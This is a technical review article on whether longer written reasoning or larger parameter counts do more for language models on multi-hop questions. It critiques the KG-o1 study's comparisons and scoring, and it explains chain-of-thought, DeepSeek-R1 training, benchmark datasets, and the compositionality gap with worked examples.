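# Does longer reasoning help language models with multi-hop questions where more parameters do not?

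## Background: multi-hop questions, written reasoning and model size

Answering a multi-hop question requires chaining two or more facts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes get such questions wrong even when they can answer correctly about each fact separately. Researchers call this shortfall the compositionality gap. To improve the answers, developers can build a model with more parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the network, or train a model of the same size to reason at length in writing before it answers. According to one claim in the literature, adding parameters brings shrinking gains on multi-hop questions, while training models to reason longer brings gains without any added size.

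### One question, two hops

Answering "Who is the spouse of the actor who played Batman in *The Dark Knight*?" takes two hops. The first identifies the actor, Christian Bale, and the second identifies his wife, Sibi Blažić. Bale is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that connects the two hops but is not named in the question. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) explains the term with a question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter, where the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. A model may have learned both facts about Bale and still fail, because it has to use the result of the first lookup in the second.

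A hop is one fact lookup or inference in a chain, but the word is used more loosely than that. According to *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023), it usually counts the passages a reader needs, however many inference steps the question takes. For example, "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" requires four passages, one for each film and one for each director, but five inference steps, because the reader must also compare the two birth dates. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the notion of a hop "somewhat abstract" and note that datasets differ a good deal as a result. Hop counts from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

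### Answering at once, in steps, or after thinking

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If it writes the answer first, it has to find Bale and then Blažić inside the network, without writing any steps. Researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning.

A standard chain of thought is a short step-by-step answer, which users usually elicit with a prompt. For the Batman question, the model might write that Christian Bale played Batman in *The Dark Knight* and that his wife is Sibi Blažić. Once it has written Bale's name, the second hop is a single-fact question. The method became standard after *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which put eight worked examples before each test question. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model gives 27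 when it answers at once, but reaches the correct answer, 9, when it writes out the subtraction and addition.

Two control experiments in the same paper help explain the gain. In one, a 137-billion-parameter model wrote a row of dots before answering school maths problems, which gave it extra tokens but no written reasoning. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither version did noticeably better than answering at once, so the benefit seems to come from writing down intermediate results in time to use them. Even so, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* that the written steps can be rationalisations after the fact rather than a faithful record of the computation.

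Thinking, or long chain of thought, is an extended trace, often thousands of tokens, that a model is trained to write before its answer. A model with this training is called a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an ordinary chain of thought, which tends to follow a single approach and cannot back out of it if it fails. A reasoning model instead breaks the problem down, reaches an interim solution, and then re-examines that solution or tries another, sometimes many times. On the Batman question, a trace might recall Bale, check that the film is the 2008 one and not a later Batman film with a different lead, and then turn to the marriage. The extra tokens add to test-time compute, the computation used to produce an answer rather than to train the model.

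When chain-of-thought prompting appeared in January 2022, it helped only very large models. Wei and colleagues saw gains in models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without them. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model whose accuracy rose with both more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking. On a 2024 competition for strong high-school mathematicians, it averaged 74%, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the raw traces or the training recipe. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights and readable traces. Since then, thinking has become a setting that users can change. Of the 21 open multimodal models in *S1Arena-MM* (2026), 13 have an official thinking mode, and one of those, Qwen3.8-27B,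 also accepts an instruction about how much effort to use.

### How a model learns to think

The best-documented recipe is DeepSeek's. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding some outputs over others. They chose problems in mathematics, programming and logic, where a program can check the final answer. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct result and for keeping its reasoning in the designated place, and no reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The algorithm then scored each attempt against its group:

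advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the reward for correctness, which is 1 or 0, has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Ignoring any other rewards, each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training, so the method needs hard problems that the model can sometimes solve.

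Responses grew steadily longer during training, although the training did not reward length, and accuracy on the 2024 edition of the same mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model from this experiment, R1-Zero, wrote responses that were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, the team added example traces and further rounds of training, including one on roughly 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. The reinforcement learning on checkable answers used problems in maths, code and logic, which are an unlikely source of new facts about actors' spouses. If thinking helps with multi-hop questions about them, it presumably does so by making better use of facts that the model already holds.

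The cheaper method is to fine-tune a model on traces that another model wrote, which is called distillation. DeepSeek used it to make smaller reasoning models from existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen3 family combines the two methods, and much research uses it because each model can answer with or without thinking. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the flagship models learned both modes from a mix of thinking and non-thinking examples, and the models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned both from the flagships. To turn thinking off, the software inserts an empty thinking block, and the model has learned to answer directly after it.

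A switch of this kind permits a matched-size comparison between a thinking and a non-thinking model with the same parameter count, ideally the same weights. This is about as clean a test as one can hope for, but it still has problems. A small Qwen3 model learned its thinking partly from a much larger teacher. "Off" can also mean more than one thing. Three of the model lines in *S1Arena-MM* scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower on images and video when the researchers left thinking on but cut it to zero tokens than when they used the official off setting. Thinking also needs a limit when it is on. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 4-billion-parameter Qwen models that, on a fair number of prompts, never stopped thinking and so never answered; its evaluators forced an end after 32,000 tokens. The choice of limit can greatly affect results. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a cooperative test built around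 a bomb that changes as teams act on it, one current model succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap.

### What counts as size

Parameter scale is the number of weights a model learns in training. It usually appears in the model's name, as in Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters. A dense model uses every parameter to produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it has both a total parameter count and a smaller count of parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active.

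Total and active parameter counts can rank models differently. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about twice the total parameters of Qwen3-14B but roughly a fifth of the active parameters (3 billion). The total is the better guide to how much a model can store, and the active count to how much computation each token gets, so researchers might reasonably use the total to study facts and the active count to study inference. Companies that sell access to closed models often publish neither. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists both counts for the open models it compares but leaves the entry for OpenAI's o3-mini blank. Most of what researchers can say about parameter scale is therefore based on models with open weights.

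### Closed book, open book and scoring

In a closed-book test the model answers from its weights alone. In an open-book test it also receives the relevant passages, usually among irrelevant ones. In *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the same questions both ways. It got 40.8% right closed-book and 72.9% right when given all the necessary Wikipedia articles. About four-fifths of the remaining errors involved arithmetic, reading tables or converting the result into the requested form. Closed-book errors can come from missing facts or faulty reasoning, and giving the model the relevant passages removes most of the errors caused by missing facts.

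Some tests are in between and make the system search for its own passages. Yang and colleagues ran a 2018 reading model first on ten paragraphs that included the two it needed, then on whatever it could retrieve from Wikipedia. On questions with a bridge entity, its score fell from 59 to 30. On questions that compare two named things, the score fell only from 55 to 51, since the question contains both names to search for.

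Those scores are F1, one of two standard measures. The other, exact match, gives a point only if the model's answer is the same string as the reference answer, usually after the scorer removes capitals, punctuation and articles. Many evaluations also accept listed alternatives, as *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) does. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer). If the reference is "Sibi Blažić" and the model writes "His wife is Sibi Blažić", precision is 2/5, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.57. Exact match is zero, even though any human would mark the answer correct.

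F1 can also give a wrong answer a high score. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The answer is John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter, and the bridge entity is his son, the 6th Earl. If a model stops after the first hop and answers "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter", five of the six words match the reference and the F1 is 0.83. Partly for such reasons, many newer benchmarks use another language model to judge the answers. Krishna and colleagues found that their automatic judge agreed with human graders on 96% of answers.

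### The datasets that recur

Five multi-hop datasets and one single-hop dataset account for much of the evidence.

| Dataset | First released | Questions | What each question requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2018 | 112,779 | mostly two paragraphs |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2020 | 192,606 | two or four paragraphs |
| MuSiQue | 2021 | about 25,000 | two to four hops |
| MINTQA | 2024 | 28,366 | up to four hops |
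| FRAMES | 2024 | 824 | 2 to 15 articles |
| SimpleQA | 2024 | 4,326 | one fact |

Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Yang and colleagues read a sample of 100 questions from the test portions and judged that about 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs. Other researchers have since argued that models can skip a hop far more often than that.

Ho and colleagues built 2WikiMultiHopQA by filling question templates with linked facts from Wikidata, a public database. A typical question is "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" The bridge entity is Summit Entertainment, and the answer is Bernd Eichinger. The wording is stiff, but Wikidata records every step of the chain.

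Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) designed *MuSiQue* to stop models from using shortcuts to answer multi-hop questions. If a model gets any one hop right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets k hops right with probability at most p^k, which is about 0.66 for p = 0.9 and four hops. But if the model can guess the last hop by itself, it can skip the rest and succeed with some probability r that doesn't fall as the chain grows. They therefore built long questions out of single-hop ones and discarded combinations where a trained model could answer a later step with the earlier answer hidden. One of the remaining questions asks for the currency used where Billy Giles died, which leads through Belfast and Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. In the usual open-book form, as *ConRAG* (2026) describes it, each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including distractors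 that look relevant. The filtering relied on 2021 models, and a current model that has memorised much more of Wikipedia can probably guess some of the answers without working through every hop.

He, Hu and colleagues (2024) built *MINTQA* from questions about facts too recent or too obscure to have appeared often in a model's training data, and they supply the sub-questions for each question. The 22 models they tested did badly on these questions. *KG-o1* (2025), the study that makes the claim about size and thinking, takes 300 of its test questions from *MINTQA*.

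The Gemini figures above come from FRAMES, a dataset of questions written by human annotators. Many of the questions require a calculation as well as lookups. For example, one asks who won the Oscar for costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won his for acting.

SimpleQA questions do not require chaining facts together. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). They kept only those that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got wrong. A grading model marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model does better on SimpleQA with thinking switched on, it must be improving at something other than chaining, perhaps by recalling the fact more reliably.

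## The claim and the study that states it

The claim that longer reasoning helps where extra size does not comes from a short analysis in *KG-o1*, a paper that Nan Wang and eight colleagues posted in August 2025. The paper is mainly about a training method that turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model using a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. While testing the method, the team compared models of different sizes and reasoning styles. They concluded that, in general, adding parameters brings diminishing returns on multi-hop questions beyond a certain size, and that a model that reasons at length does better on them than a model of the same size that does not. Their results partly support the conclusion about reasoning but give almost no support to the one about size.

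### How the KG-o1 models learned to think

The team started from 1,000 entities in a subset of Freebase, a public knowledge graph, and followed links from each one to collect small networks of facts. GPT-4o turned these networks into questions of two to six hops, and 5,030 of the questions went into the training set. One question asks for a musician whose place of origin is also where the actor William Powell and the director Richard Thorpe died, and who received an award nomination for the music of *The Quiet Man*. The expected answer is Victor Young.

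A language model then wrote a thinking trace for each training question. For each sub-question, it received the relevant facts from the graph, the correct answer, and an instruction to write "significantly more" segments than the previous draft contained. So the traces are long partly because the model was told to write more, and it never had to search for anything. R1, by contrast, developed its long traces while trying to find answers by itself. This difference may affect quality. On the Victor Young question, the trained 14-billion-parameter model first concludes that both men died in Los Angeles, later says, without explaining the change, that they died in Palm Springs, and ends with the right name.

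Supervised fine-tuning first taught a base model to imitate the traces. Direct preference optimisation then trained it on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. When the fine-tuned model answered a training question correctly, the team preferred its response to the original trace. When it answered wrongly, they preferred the original trace to a standard chain of thought from GPT-4o. They applied this training to Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason by training on R1's traces.

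### What the team compared

The tests used 500 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, 300 from MINTQA, and 307 from the team's own set, KG-MHQA. The KG-MHQA test questions come from the same process as the training questions but involve different entities, and two graduate students checked them by hand. The team also removed MINTQA questions whose entities appeared in the training data.

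Besides their own models, they tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five existing reasoning models. The models without long thinking all wrote a standard chain of thought, so the comparison is between long and short written reasoning. These are the exact-match scores, in per cent, for the models that matter most to the two conclusions:

| Model | Long thinking | KG-MHQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MINTQA |
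|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 33.22 | 62.40 | 53.20 | 78.00 |
| GPT-4o | no | 42.02 | 70.00 | 56.40 | 78.33 |
| o1-mini | yes | 41.69 | 42.60 | 49.80 | 75.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 44.95 | 67.00 | 57.00 | 85.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | no | 29.97 | 57.20 | 42.20 | 61.00 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | yes | 37.78 | 54.20 | 48.02 | 69.23 |
| KG-o1-14B | yes | 45.60 | 62.40 | 51.00 | 72.33 |

To interpret such scores, the team wanted to separate knowledge from reasoning. They considered a direct separation impossible, so they "link knowledge ability to parameter scale and reasoning ability to reasoning paradigms". Under this assumption, a larger model's improvement at chaining facts counts as knowledge, and a thinking model's improvement at recalling facts counts as reasoning. The scores therefore cannot show that size supplies knowledge and thinking supplies reasoning, because the team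 assumed this before looking at them.

### Diminishing returns from size

The main evidence for diminishing returns is the step from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o, which added only 0.33 points on MINTQA, or one question out of 300. *KG-o1* describes the trend on the other three sets as similar, but the gains there were 8.80 points on KG-MHQA, 7.60 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 3.20 on HotpotQA. Even on MINTQA, F1 rose by 4.18 points. GPT-4o still had room to improve on that set, since R1 scored 7 points higher.

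A more basic problem is that OpenAI has not published the size of either model. Nobody outside the company can say how many extra parameters produced these gains, or whether the two models also differ in training data. Showing diminishing returns would require at least three models of known size from the same family, trained in the same way, because two sizes can show only that scale helps. The study has only two such models without long thinking, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and the larger one scored between 15 and 39 points higher.

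### Thinking at equal size

The study's fairest comparison for the second conclusion is between R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which have the same number of parameters and were not trained on the team's questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the thinking model, scored 7.8 points higher on KG-MHQA, 3.0 lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 5.8 higher on HotpotQA and 8.2 higher on MINTQA.

The tests are small, so the 95% margin on the difference between the two models' scores is roughly 6 points on the 500-question sets and 7.5 points on the other two, treating the scores as independent samples. The gains on KG-MHQA and MINTQA barely exceed that margin, and the other two differences are within it. A question-by-question comparison could narrow the margins. R1-Distill's 69.23% on MINTQA is also not a possible score on 300 questions, since 207 correct answers would give 69.00% and 208 would give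 69.33%. It does fit 207 out of 299. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, scored 48.40% on the same set, which would fit 121 out of 250. If the team left out responses that never reached an answer, that would inflate the scores of models that sometimes fail to finish. But some of the non-thinking models have impossible scores too, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

Comparisons between models of different or unknown size give mixed results. GPT-4o beat R1 by 3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, as the team acknowledges, and came within a point of it on HotpotQA. On a set of medical questions, GPT-4o scored 25.24% and R1 scored 17.49%. OpenAI's o1-mini scored lower than GPT-4o-mini on every set except KG-MHQA.

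The team relies more on the gains from its own training. KG-o1-14B beat the Qwen model it started from by 15.6 points on KG-MHQA, 5.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 8.8 on HotpotQA and 11.3 on MINTQA. But KG-o1-14B had also studied 5,030 multi-hop questions that its base model had not. One of the team's own control experiments helps to separate the two effects. They fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter model on the questions and final answers alone, without any thinking traces:

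| Training of Qwen2.5-14B | KG-MHQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MINTQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard chain of thought) | 29.97 | 57.20 | 42.20 | 61.00 |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 43.65 | 36.80 | 42.40 | 60.00 |
| Fine-tuning on thinking traces | 41.37 | 59.20 | 48.60 | 68.33 |
| Traces, then preference training | 45.60 | 62.40 | 51.00 | 72.33 |

On KG-MHQA, training on answers alone produced 13.7 of the 15.6 points gained, slightly more than fine-tuning on the traces did. Most of the gain on that set therefore seems to come from practice on similar questions. On the three outside sets, answer-only training didn't help, and it substantially lowered the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while fine-tuning on traces added 2.0, 6.4 and 7.3 points over the untrained model. This is the best evidence in the study that the traces themselves help. However, the study doesn't include a model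 fine-tuned on short chains of thought written from the same facts, so the gain might come from seeing worked solutions of any length.

The main results for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B after KG-o1 training need correcting before anyone uses them, because they match a row from the control experiments labelled Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with preference training only. Each row has sixteen numbers, and no corresponding pair differs by more than 0.01. Two different models would not match this closely by chance, so at least one label is presumably wrong. If the numbers belong to R1-Distill, KG-o1 training made it worse on all four datasets. If they belong to Qwen, the study contains no result for R1-Distill after training.

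### Better answers or shorter answers

The KG-o1 training appears to have taught models to give answers in the form that exact match requires. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B had an exact match of 21.67% on MINTQA, but its recall was 85.50% and its precision 29.58%. Its answers contained most of the reference words, along with many others. After training, exact match rose to 50.00% and recall fell to 75.26%.

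Exact match rose in all six combinations of Qwen size and outside set, while recall fell in five and stayed level in the sixth. Longer answers tend to get higher recall, so the fall doesn't prove that the trained models knew or reasoned less. Still, some of the improvement in exact match must come from shorter answers, though it is hard to say how much. Answer format can also lower thinking models' exact-match scores. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, o1-mini was almost 20 points behind GPT-4o-mini on exact match but had slightly higher recall, 78.90% against 78.02%.

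Other studies have had the same problem. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked models to put the final answer in a marked box. A 125-billion-parameter Qwen model left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 direct answers to school maths questions. A strict scorer rejects all of those, whether or not the number is right, so the researchers also used a scorer that accepts correct answers in the wrong format. Rescoring the KG-o1 outputs with a similar scorer would show how much of the gain remains.

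Thinking models could also output up to 8,192 tokens, while the others were limited to 1,024. Thinking models need more tokens, and 1,024 is usually plenty for a short chain of thought. But if a non-thinking model reached the limit before giving its final answer, the cutoff would look like a failure of reasoning. Giving every model the larger limit would have removed this doubt and taken little extra compute.

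### What "knowledge" means when the documents are supplied

A dataset's name does not show whether a test was closed-book or open-book. *Dr3* (2024) uses 500 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and withholds the paragraphs that come with them. *Leveraging Structured Information for Explainable Multi-hop Question Answering and Reasoning* (2023) also uses 500 questions from each dataset, but supplies the paragraphs that contain the needed facts. With those paragraphs and two worked examples, the much older GPT-3.5 reached 59% exact match on HotpotQA, higher than any model scored in the KG-o1 study. The question samples differ, but the choice of passages and examples can evidently matter more than several years of progress in models. On MINTQA, He and colleagues test models both ways, from their weights alone and with retrieved passages, as separate strategies.

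The models in the KG-o1 study almost certainly received passages. The team lists an average document length for each of the four test sets, from about 985 for 2WikiMultiHopQA to 1,792 for HotpotQA (presumably in words or tokens). For the medical questions, they say they used the provided contexts as input. Their error examples also include a list of "Relevant Documents" under the question, and they attribute one mistake to the model wrongly combining two of those documents.

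Supplying passages raises scores a good deal, as it did for Gemini 1.5 Pro on FRAMES. In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), the 7-billion-parameter MPT-7B-8K-Instruct scored 14.88% on HotpotQA closed-book and between 39% and 59% with full passages, depending on where the two relevant passages stood among the others and whether the prompt asked for a chain of thought. When passages are supplied, much of a model's score comes from finding and combining the facts in them. A larger model may do that better, but the improvement is weak evidence of how many facts it has stored. So even a properly measured plateau between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o would not have shown diminishing returns in what the team calls "knowledge capacity".

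The team's error analysis has the same difficulty. They sorted 100 errors by hand into knowledge errors and logic errors. Their example of a knowledge error is a question about a show that shares its Netflix genre with two others, one featuring Meryl Streep and the other Anil Kapoor and Mary Lynn Rajskub. The supplied documents place *Angels in America*, *Charmed*, *24* and *The Muppet Show* in the genre "Television". KG-o1 treated the genre as drama and answered *24*, one of the two shows described in the clues. The reference answer is *Charmed*, although *The Muppet Show* seems to fit equally well. The documents contained every fact the model needed, so this is a mistake in reading or in following the question. The team also reports that its training greatly reduced knowledge errors on KG-MHQA. By its own classification, training a model to think improved its "knowledge" at a fixed size,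 which is hard to reconcile with linking knowledge to parameter count.

Written reasoning may also help less when the model is given the passages. Ariel and colleagues gave their models the ten HotpotQA passages for each question and found that prompting for a standard chain of thought added a median of only 0.7 points over a direct answer. Long thinking might add more, and a closed-book test could easily give a different result because the model must first recall each fact.

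### Three claims in one

"Thinking helps where size does not" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be irrelevant to another:

- (a) Thinking helps at a fixed size.
- (b) Thinking helps more than multiplying the number of parameters by some stated factor.
- (c) Thinking repairs failures that a larger model without thinking still makes.

Testing them takes up to four kinds of result, for a small and a large model, each with and without long thinking. The Qwen2.5 models in *KG-o1* happen to fill all four cells. The numbers are exact-match scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MINTQA, in that order:

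| | Without long thinking | With long thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (7 billion) | A: 29.0 / 13.4 / 21.7 | B: 32.4 / 25.4 / 50.0 |
| Large model (14 billion) | C: 57.2 / 42.2 / 61.0 | D: 62.4 / 51.0 / 72.3 |

Each reading needs different cells:

| Reading | Cells needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Helps at fixed size | A and B, or C and D | B beats A, or D beats C |
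| (b) Helps more than a stated multiple of size | B and C | B beats C |
| (c) Repairs what size does not | all four, with scores on the single facts | B and D fix failures that C leaves |

Reading (a) is the easiest to test and the only one that the study supports, subject to the problems with training data and answer format. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) avoided the training-data problem by using Qwen3's thinking switch. With thinking on, the models improved on the full questions but stayed about level on the sub-questions. Such a test must also specify what the non-thinking model may write. Ariel and colleagues found that 29 open-weight models, told not to show any working on maths questions, still wrote more than a few words about a third of the time. They also found that on HotpotQA, forcing a direct answer instead of asking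 for one reversed which of two models gained more from chain of thought in 21% of pairs.

Reading (b) needs a stated size multiple, because thinking might help more than doubling a model's size but less than increasing it tenfold. The test needs only cells B and C, since the gain from thinking (B − A) exceeds the gain from size (C − A) exactly when B exceeds C. For a factor of two, the KG-o1 results point against the claim. The 14-billion-parameter model without long thinking beat the 7-billion-parameter model with it by 24.8, 16.8 and 11.0 points on the three outside sets. Answer format can't easily explain these gaps, because the larger model also had higher F1, precision and recall. The two models roughly tied only on KG-MHQA, at 30.29% for the small thinking model and 29.97% for the large one. A better thinking method might well reverse the result, and comparing the two with equal compute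 would be a separate test.

Testing reading (c) requires knowing which questions each model gets right, not just its overall score. If a larger model scores 28 points higher, some of the gain may come from better chaining and some from questions where the small model lacked a fact or misread a passage. A researcher would start from the questions in a small model's compositionality gap and count how many the small model gets right with thinking and how many the larger model gets right without it. Testing the larger model with thinking on the questions it still misses would then show whether thinking helps at that size. Wang and colleagues ran all four models but published no scores on the single facts. For MINTQA at least, they could have measured these with the sub-questions and answers that come with the dataset.

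## Testing whether the model knows each fact on its own

The most direct way to separate missing knowledge from faulty chaining is to ask a model about each fact on its own and then ask the combined question. In the Batman example, that means asking who played Batman in *The Dark Knight*, who Christian Bale's wife is, and then who is married to the actor who played Batman in that film. If a model gets the first two right and the third wrong, missing knowledge probably wasn't the cause.

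Small models still often fail to combine facts they know. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three of them on 20 chains, such as from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. Qwen3-1.7B got all 40 single-hop questions right but only 12 of the 20 combined ones. A typical mistake was to stop at the bridge entity, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

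### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure of these failures in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. For two-hop questions, it is:

compositionality gap = (questions with both hops right and the combined answer wrong) / (questions with both hops right)

For Qwen3-1.7B on the 20 chains, this is 8/20, or 40%.

The denominator includes only questions where the model answers both single hops correctly, so a model can get many more combined questions right while its gap stays the same. Suppose a small model and a larger one each answer 1,000 two-hop questions, and neither ever gets a combined question right without knowing both facts:

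| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both facts | 500 | 750 |
| Combines them correctly | 300 | 450 |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 questions | 30% | 45% |
| Compositionality gap | 200/500 = 40% | 300/750 = 40% |

Under that assumption, accuracy is the share of questions with both facts known, multiplied by (1 − gap). This gives 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 for the small model and 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 for the larger one. The larger model does better only because it knows more facts. The small model would have to cut its gap from 40% to 10% to reach 45% without learning more facts.

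Studies use different denominators for this gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, word their definition as a proportion of examples but plot the gap as a share of the examples with every hop right. They find that it persists in newer models but shrinks with size. As a share of all 1,000 questions, the gap in the example above would grow from 20% to 30%. Two studies can therefore disagree about whether size helps just because they use different denominators.

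### What happened with GPT-3

Press and colleagues measured the gap in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which came in several sizes. They wrote Compositional Celebrities, a dataset of 8,693 questions of 17 types. Fourteen types ask for a fact about the country where a celebrity was born, such as its capital, currency or calling code. The other three ask about the celebrity's year of birth, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year. They aimed to pair facts that are each fairly common but unlikely to appear together in training text, so that the model would have to chain them.

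The gap stayed at roughly 40% as the models grew. Larger models did better on both kinds of question, but their accuracy rose faster on single-hop questions than on combined ones. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the team concluded that larger models store and retrieve more information but are no better at drawing inferences from it. This is probably the best-known evidence for the view that adding parameters doesn't help with chaining facts.

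The team then tried to narrow the gap with a prompt called self-ask. The prompt contains an example in which the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats this until it can give the final answer. In one test, the team asked GPT-3 who was US president when superconductivity was discovered. GPT-3 got this wrong when it answered directly or with a standard chain of thought. With self-ask, it first had to find the year of the discovery (1911) and then who was president that year (William Howard Taft), and it answered correctly.

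Self-ask narrowed the gap or closed it, depending on the GPT-3 model. Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Augmented Language Models* that it also beat standard chain of thought on the datasets the team built to measure the gap. So written steps fixed failures that extra size had not. But the steps were short and the models had no training in long reasoning, so the result supports writing down the bridge entity rather than thinking for thousands of tokens. Connecting self-ask to Google Search raised accuracy further, but search can supply facts the model lacks, so the extra gain isn't evidence of better chaining.

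### Why a constant gap is hard to interpret

Larger models could be better at chaining even if the gap stays constant, because each model's gap is measured on a different set of questions. In the worked example, the larger model knows both facts for 250 questions where the small model does not. Those facts are probably more obscure, and may be harder to combine. Suppose the larger model combines the facts correctly in 340 of the original 500 questions and 110 of the extra 250. Its gap is then 32% on the original questions, compared with the small model's 40%, and 56% on the extra ones. Its overall gap is still 40%, even though it is better at chaining.

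Yang, Kassner and colleagues avoid this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) by comparing models only on questions where every model knows both facts. This makes the sample smaller and tilts it towards easy facts, because a question is dropped if the weakest model is missing either fact.

They also found a problem with Compositional Celebrities itself. They searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and found at least one document mentioning both the celebrity and the answer for 85.3% of the questions, and for 100% of those about the capital of the birth country. A model that has seen the two names together may guess the answer without chaining any facts, which would make the measured gap too small. But the gap did not shrink as models grew, even though larger models presumably remember more of these associations,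 which should if anything have reduced it.

The dataset also tests fewer distinct facts than its number of questions suggests. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) reuses 6,547 of the birthplace questions and lists only 117 countries as bridge entities, so the same second hop must recur many times.

An older study shows that models can often answer a multi-hop question correctly without knowing the steps. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, wrote sub-questions for 1,000 HotpotQA questions and gave them to three reading models, along with the relevant passages. Each model got at least one sub-question wrong for 50% to 60% of the original questions it answered correctly. In one example, a model gave the right year for a Guns N' Roses promo for an Arnold Schwarzenegger film but named the wrong film. It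 had probably matched the band's name to a nearby date in the text.

Yet the compositionality gap of these models, calculated from the same results, was only about 9% to 18%. A low gap is weak evidence of chaining because it covers only the questions where the model gets both hops right, and leaves out correct answers it reached some other way. Strict scoring caused part of the mismatch, but with more lenient matching, 38% to 49% of right answers still had a wrong sub-answer.

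Lucky answers to the single-hop questions cause the opposite error. Suppose a model chains facts perfectly but recalls any given fact correctly only 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. It answers both single-hop questions correctly 64% of the time. It must recall both facts again for the combined question, so it will fail that question 36% of the time, and a researcher would measure a compositionality gap of 36%.

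### The double-gate protocol

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, try to remove this error with two checks, or gates, which a model must pass on each question before they test it on the combination:

- Atomic gate: the model answers each fact correctly and consistently across several rewordings.
- Sub-question gate: the model also answers each sub-question correctly by itself, in the form in which the chain uses it.

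They use the term "residual composition failure" for the share of these questions where the combined answer is still wrong. In the example with 80% recall, the model would recall a fact under all four independent rewordings only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so the gates would remove most of the unreliable facts.

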